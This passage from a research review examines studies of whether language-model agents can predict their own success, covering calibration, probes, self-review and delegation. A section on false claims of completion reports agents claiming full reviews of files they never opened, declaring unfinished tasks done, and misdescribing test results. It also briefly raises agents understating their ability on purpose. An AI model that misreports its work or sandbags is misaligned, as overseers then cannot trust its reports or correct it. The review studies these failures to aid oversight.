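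In later experiments, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. The researchers switched off the models' private reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

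Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, moved to longer work, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted the task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The forecaster could read the code but not run it. It made one forecast before the attempt and another when it reviewed the finished work, and in a variant of the review its instructions were to look for bugs first. The table gives the overestimate in percentage points, followed by the AUROC:

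| Model | Actual success rate | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Review that looks for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

Before the attempt, Gemini's forecasts of success averaged 99%, so they barely differed between tasks. Asking three models didn't help much either. All three agreed on whether the attempt would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

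Some of the overconfidence may come from faulty tests that reject correct work, since OpenAI considers a quarter or more of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken. But even if Gemini's solution to every broken task had been correct, that would not explain the whole gap between the 77% average chance of success it estimated in its reviews and its 22% success rate.

A model's internal activity may contain information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its output. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict success from this activity before the model began its answer. On mathematics problems, the probe for the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.61 for question length alone. With GPT-OSS-20B, more reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 86.6%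 to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe still reached 0.76, so much of the information was probably still there but harder to extract.

The probes were accurate enough to be used to choose which of several models should receive each question. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. But the researchers fitted the probes to recorded successes and failures, so the predictions are the researchers' knowledge. The model may be unable to use or report the same information, like the robot whose arm contains a switch that its program never reads. The experiments also covered single answers, where less can go wrong after the start than in a task that lasts for hours.

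### Whether experience helps

An agent might learn from its record that it is overconfident. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the problem and lost $1 if it failed, and it could see all its earlier results. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. On average, accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

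GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, down to about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. It didn't get better at telling which problems it could solve, but its forecasts already distinguished them to some extent, so being more selective helped. Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so most of their losses came from overconfidence.

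Working on a task does not reliably improve an agent's forecast of whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new forecast after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models discriminated between success and failure significantly better after the attempt than at the first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

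In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, forecasts instead fell during the work. Claude Opus 4.5, when reviewing attempts in progress, gave an average 58% chance of success a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters. But forecasts fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so an owner who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have lost many successful runs.

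*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, in agents that search the web, early confidence is less reliable than final confidence because it often concerns a line of search that the agent later drops. Five models answered difficult research questions and stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of this confidence was about 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. On one set of questions, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average run did so 8.5 times. Li and colleagues found that letting an agent finish, and starting again if its final confidence was low, worked better than intervening partway through.

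Final confidence was much more informative here than in the code reviews studied by Kaddour and colleagues. A likely reason is that a research agent can check its answer against every clue in the question, while a coding agent can't see the tests its work has to pass.

An AUROC can also be high when an agent's confidence reflects only how hard each task is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates this from the ability to predict the outcome of a particular attempt by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to the Brier score. On recorded runs in three text-based environments, the model's AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did about as well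 or better in two of the three. When the trained model acted in a simulated household, its confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it would fail. Its confidence was less accurate at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

An outsider with good records can often recognise hard tasks too. In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), which tests search agents, raw forecasts of success had a Brier score of 0.237, where lower is better. Always forecasting the overall success rate scored 0.215, and a simple statistical model fitted to 120 earlier questions scored 0.180. An owner with those records would have predicted success more accurately by using either of these methods instead of the raw forecasts.

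### Forecasts after the attempt

The newest models still overestimate their finished work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours for each. Agents could develop their solutions on example cases but were scored on hidden ones. A score of 0 represents the solution the agent starts with, and 100 represents an estimate of the best attainable result. Each model later read the logs of its own runs and forecast its scores on the hidden cases.

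All 14 models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. Their ranges should have contained the true score 80% of the time but did so only 55% of the time. Solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, while the models forecast a drop of only 5.5 points. In about half the runs, the model mentioned a risk that its solution would not work beyond the examples, but the forecasts in those runs were just as far off.

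More checking didn't solve the problem, because the agents' checks resembled the examples they already had. Cole and colleagues gave some agents an extra hour and told them to keep a change only if it did better on the example cases. The agents kept their old solution more often, but their hidden scores did not improve.

The forecasts were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the one of eight attempts with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the gain from a perfect choice, compared with 50% for picking by the score on the example cases.

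In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. In one case, a reviewer without these instructions gave an 85% chance of being correct to a one-line repair that later failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. For Claude and Gemini, the instructions lowered forecasts more for failed work than for successful work, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, they lowered both about equally, so the reviewer became more pessimistic without getting better at recognising failures.

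### Whether newer models forecast better

There is little sign that models are getting steadily better at forecasting their own success. In the experiment on short Python problems, newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to be getting better at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they wouldn't, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. In *OWE-Bench*, even recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overestimated their scores, and Gemini 4 Argon did so by 40 points. The studies use different tasks and ask for forecasts in different ways, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much any developer's models have improved.

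Better performance can also look like better self-knowledge. If the agent that always forecasts 80% improves until it succeeds on 80% of its tasks, its Brier score falls from 0.34 to 0.16 and it becomes perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is still 0.5, and it will be overconfident again on harder tasks.

### False claims of completion

An agent's claim to have finished is often wrong, even when its own records show that the work is incomplete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context. A program counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file.

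The agents opened every file in only 32% of 1,140 runs. Another language model then compared their reports with the list of opened files. These are the results for four of the models and for all 12:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
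| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

An agent's claim to have reviewed everything was therefore weak evidence. Agents made this claim falsely in 409 runs and opened every file in only 366, so at most 47% of the claims were true. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. More capable models were not more honest about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to open more files, but agents still gave misleading reports of most reviews that remained incomplete.

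Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, which they designed to be demanding and refined mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates may be much lower in ordinary work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar problem in AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks that a program grades by checking the final state of a database. Agents that explicitly signalled completion claimed success in 76% of their failures. Some had read the data, changed nothing and reported that the job was done. Language models used as graders tended to accept these reports because they were worded confidently. Asking another model to read an agent's summary may therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

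Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even when the task has succeeded, a report may misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain.

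### Using self-reports to delegate work

How good a forecast has to be depends on what a mistake costs. If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, an owner should accept a task when the probability of success is above 50%. If failure costs $4, the threshold rises to 80%. If an agent then forecasts 85% on every task but succeeds on only half, an owner who relies on its forecasts would accept every task and lose an average of $1.50 on each.

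An owner who has kept records can correct for overconfidence by replacing each forecast with the success rate that followed similar forecasts. For example, a forecast of 85% might be corrected to 50%. This improves calibration, but it doesn't help the owner decide which tasks to accept if the agent forecasts 85% for all of them. The correction may also fail on new kinds of work. On two *OWE-Bench* tasks, which required solutions that worked on new machines or in new regions, agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. A correction based on the average overestimate of 21 points would have been much too small.

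Self-reports are most useful when the owner only needs to rank options and a mistake would do little harm. The owner can use them to choose which of several attempts to examine first, or to restart a research run if the agent reported low confidence at the end. If an agent reports that it skipped some files, they can have someone review them.

An agent's forecast of its own success can't settle a dispute about whether it has an ability. If a developer and a customer disagree and the agent forecasts a 90% chance of success, the customer learns little unless somebody has measured how often such forecasts come true on similar jobs. That measurement requires results from an independent grader, and those results are more direct evidence of the agent's ability than its forecast is. A forecast of failure doesn't settle the dispute either, since the agent may have a working strategy that its forecast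 doesn't account for, or may be deliberately understating its ability.

An agent can help settle the dispute by giving details that others can check. An evaluator has to trust a robot that says only "I can open the safe," but he can test "the combination is 34125" by dialing the number. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of a program produced the required output in both of its test cases. The records showed that the final file differed from every version the model had run, so it could not have seen that version produce the output.
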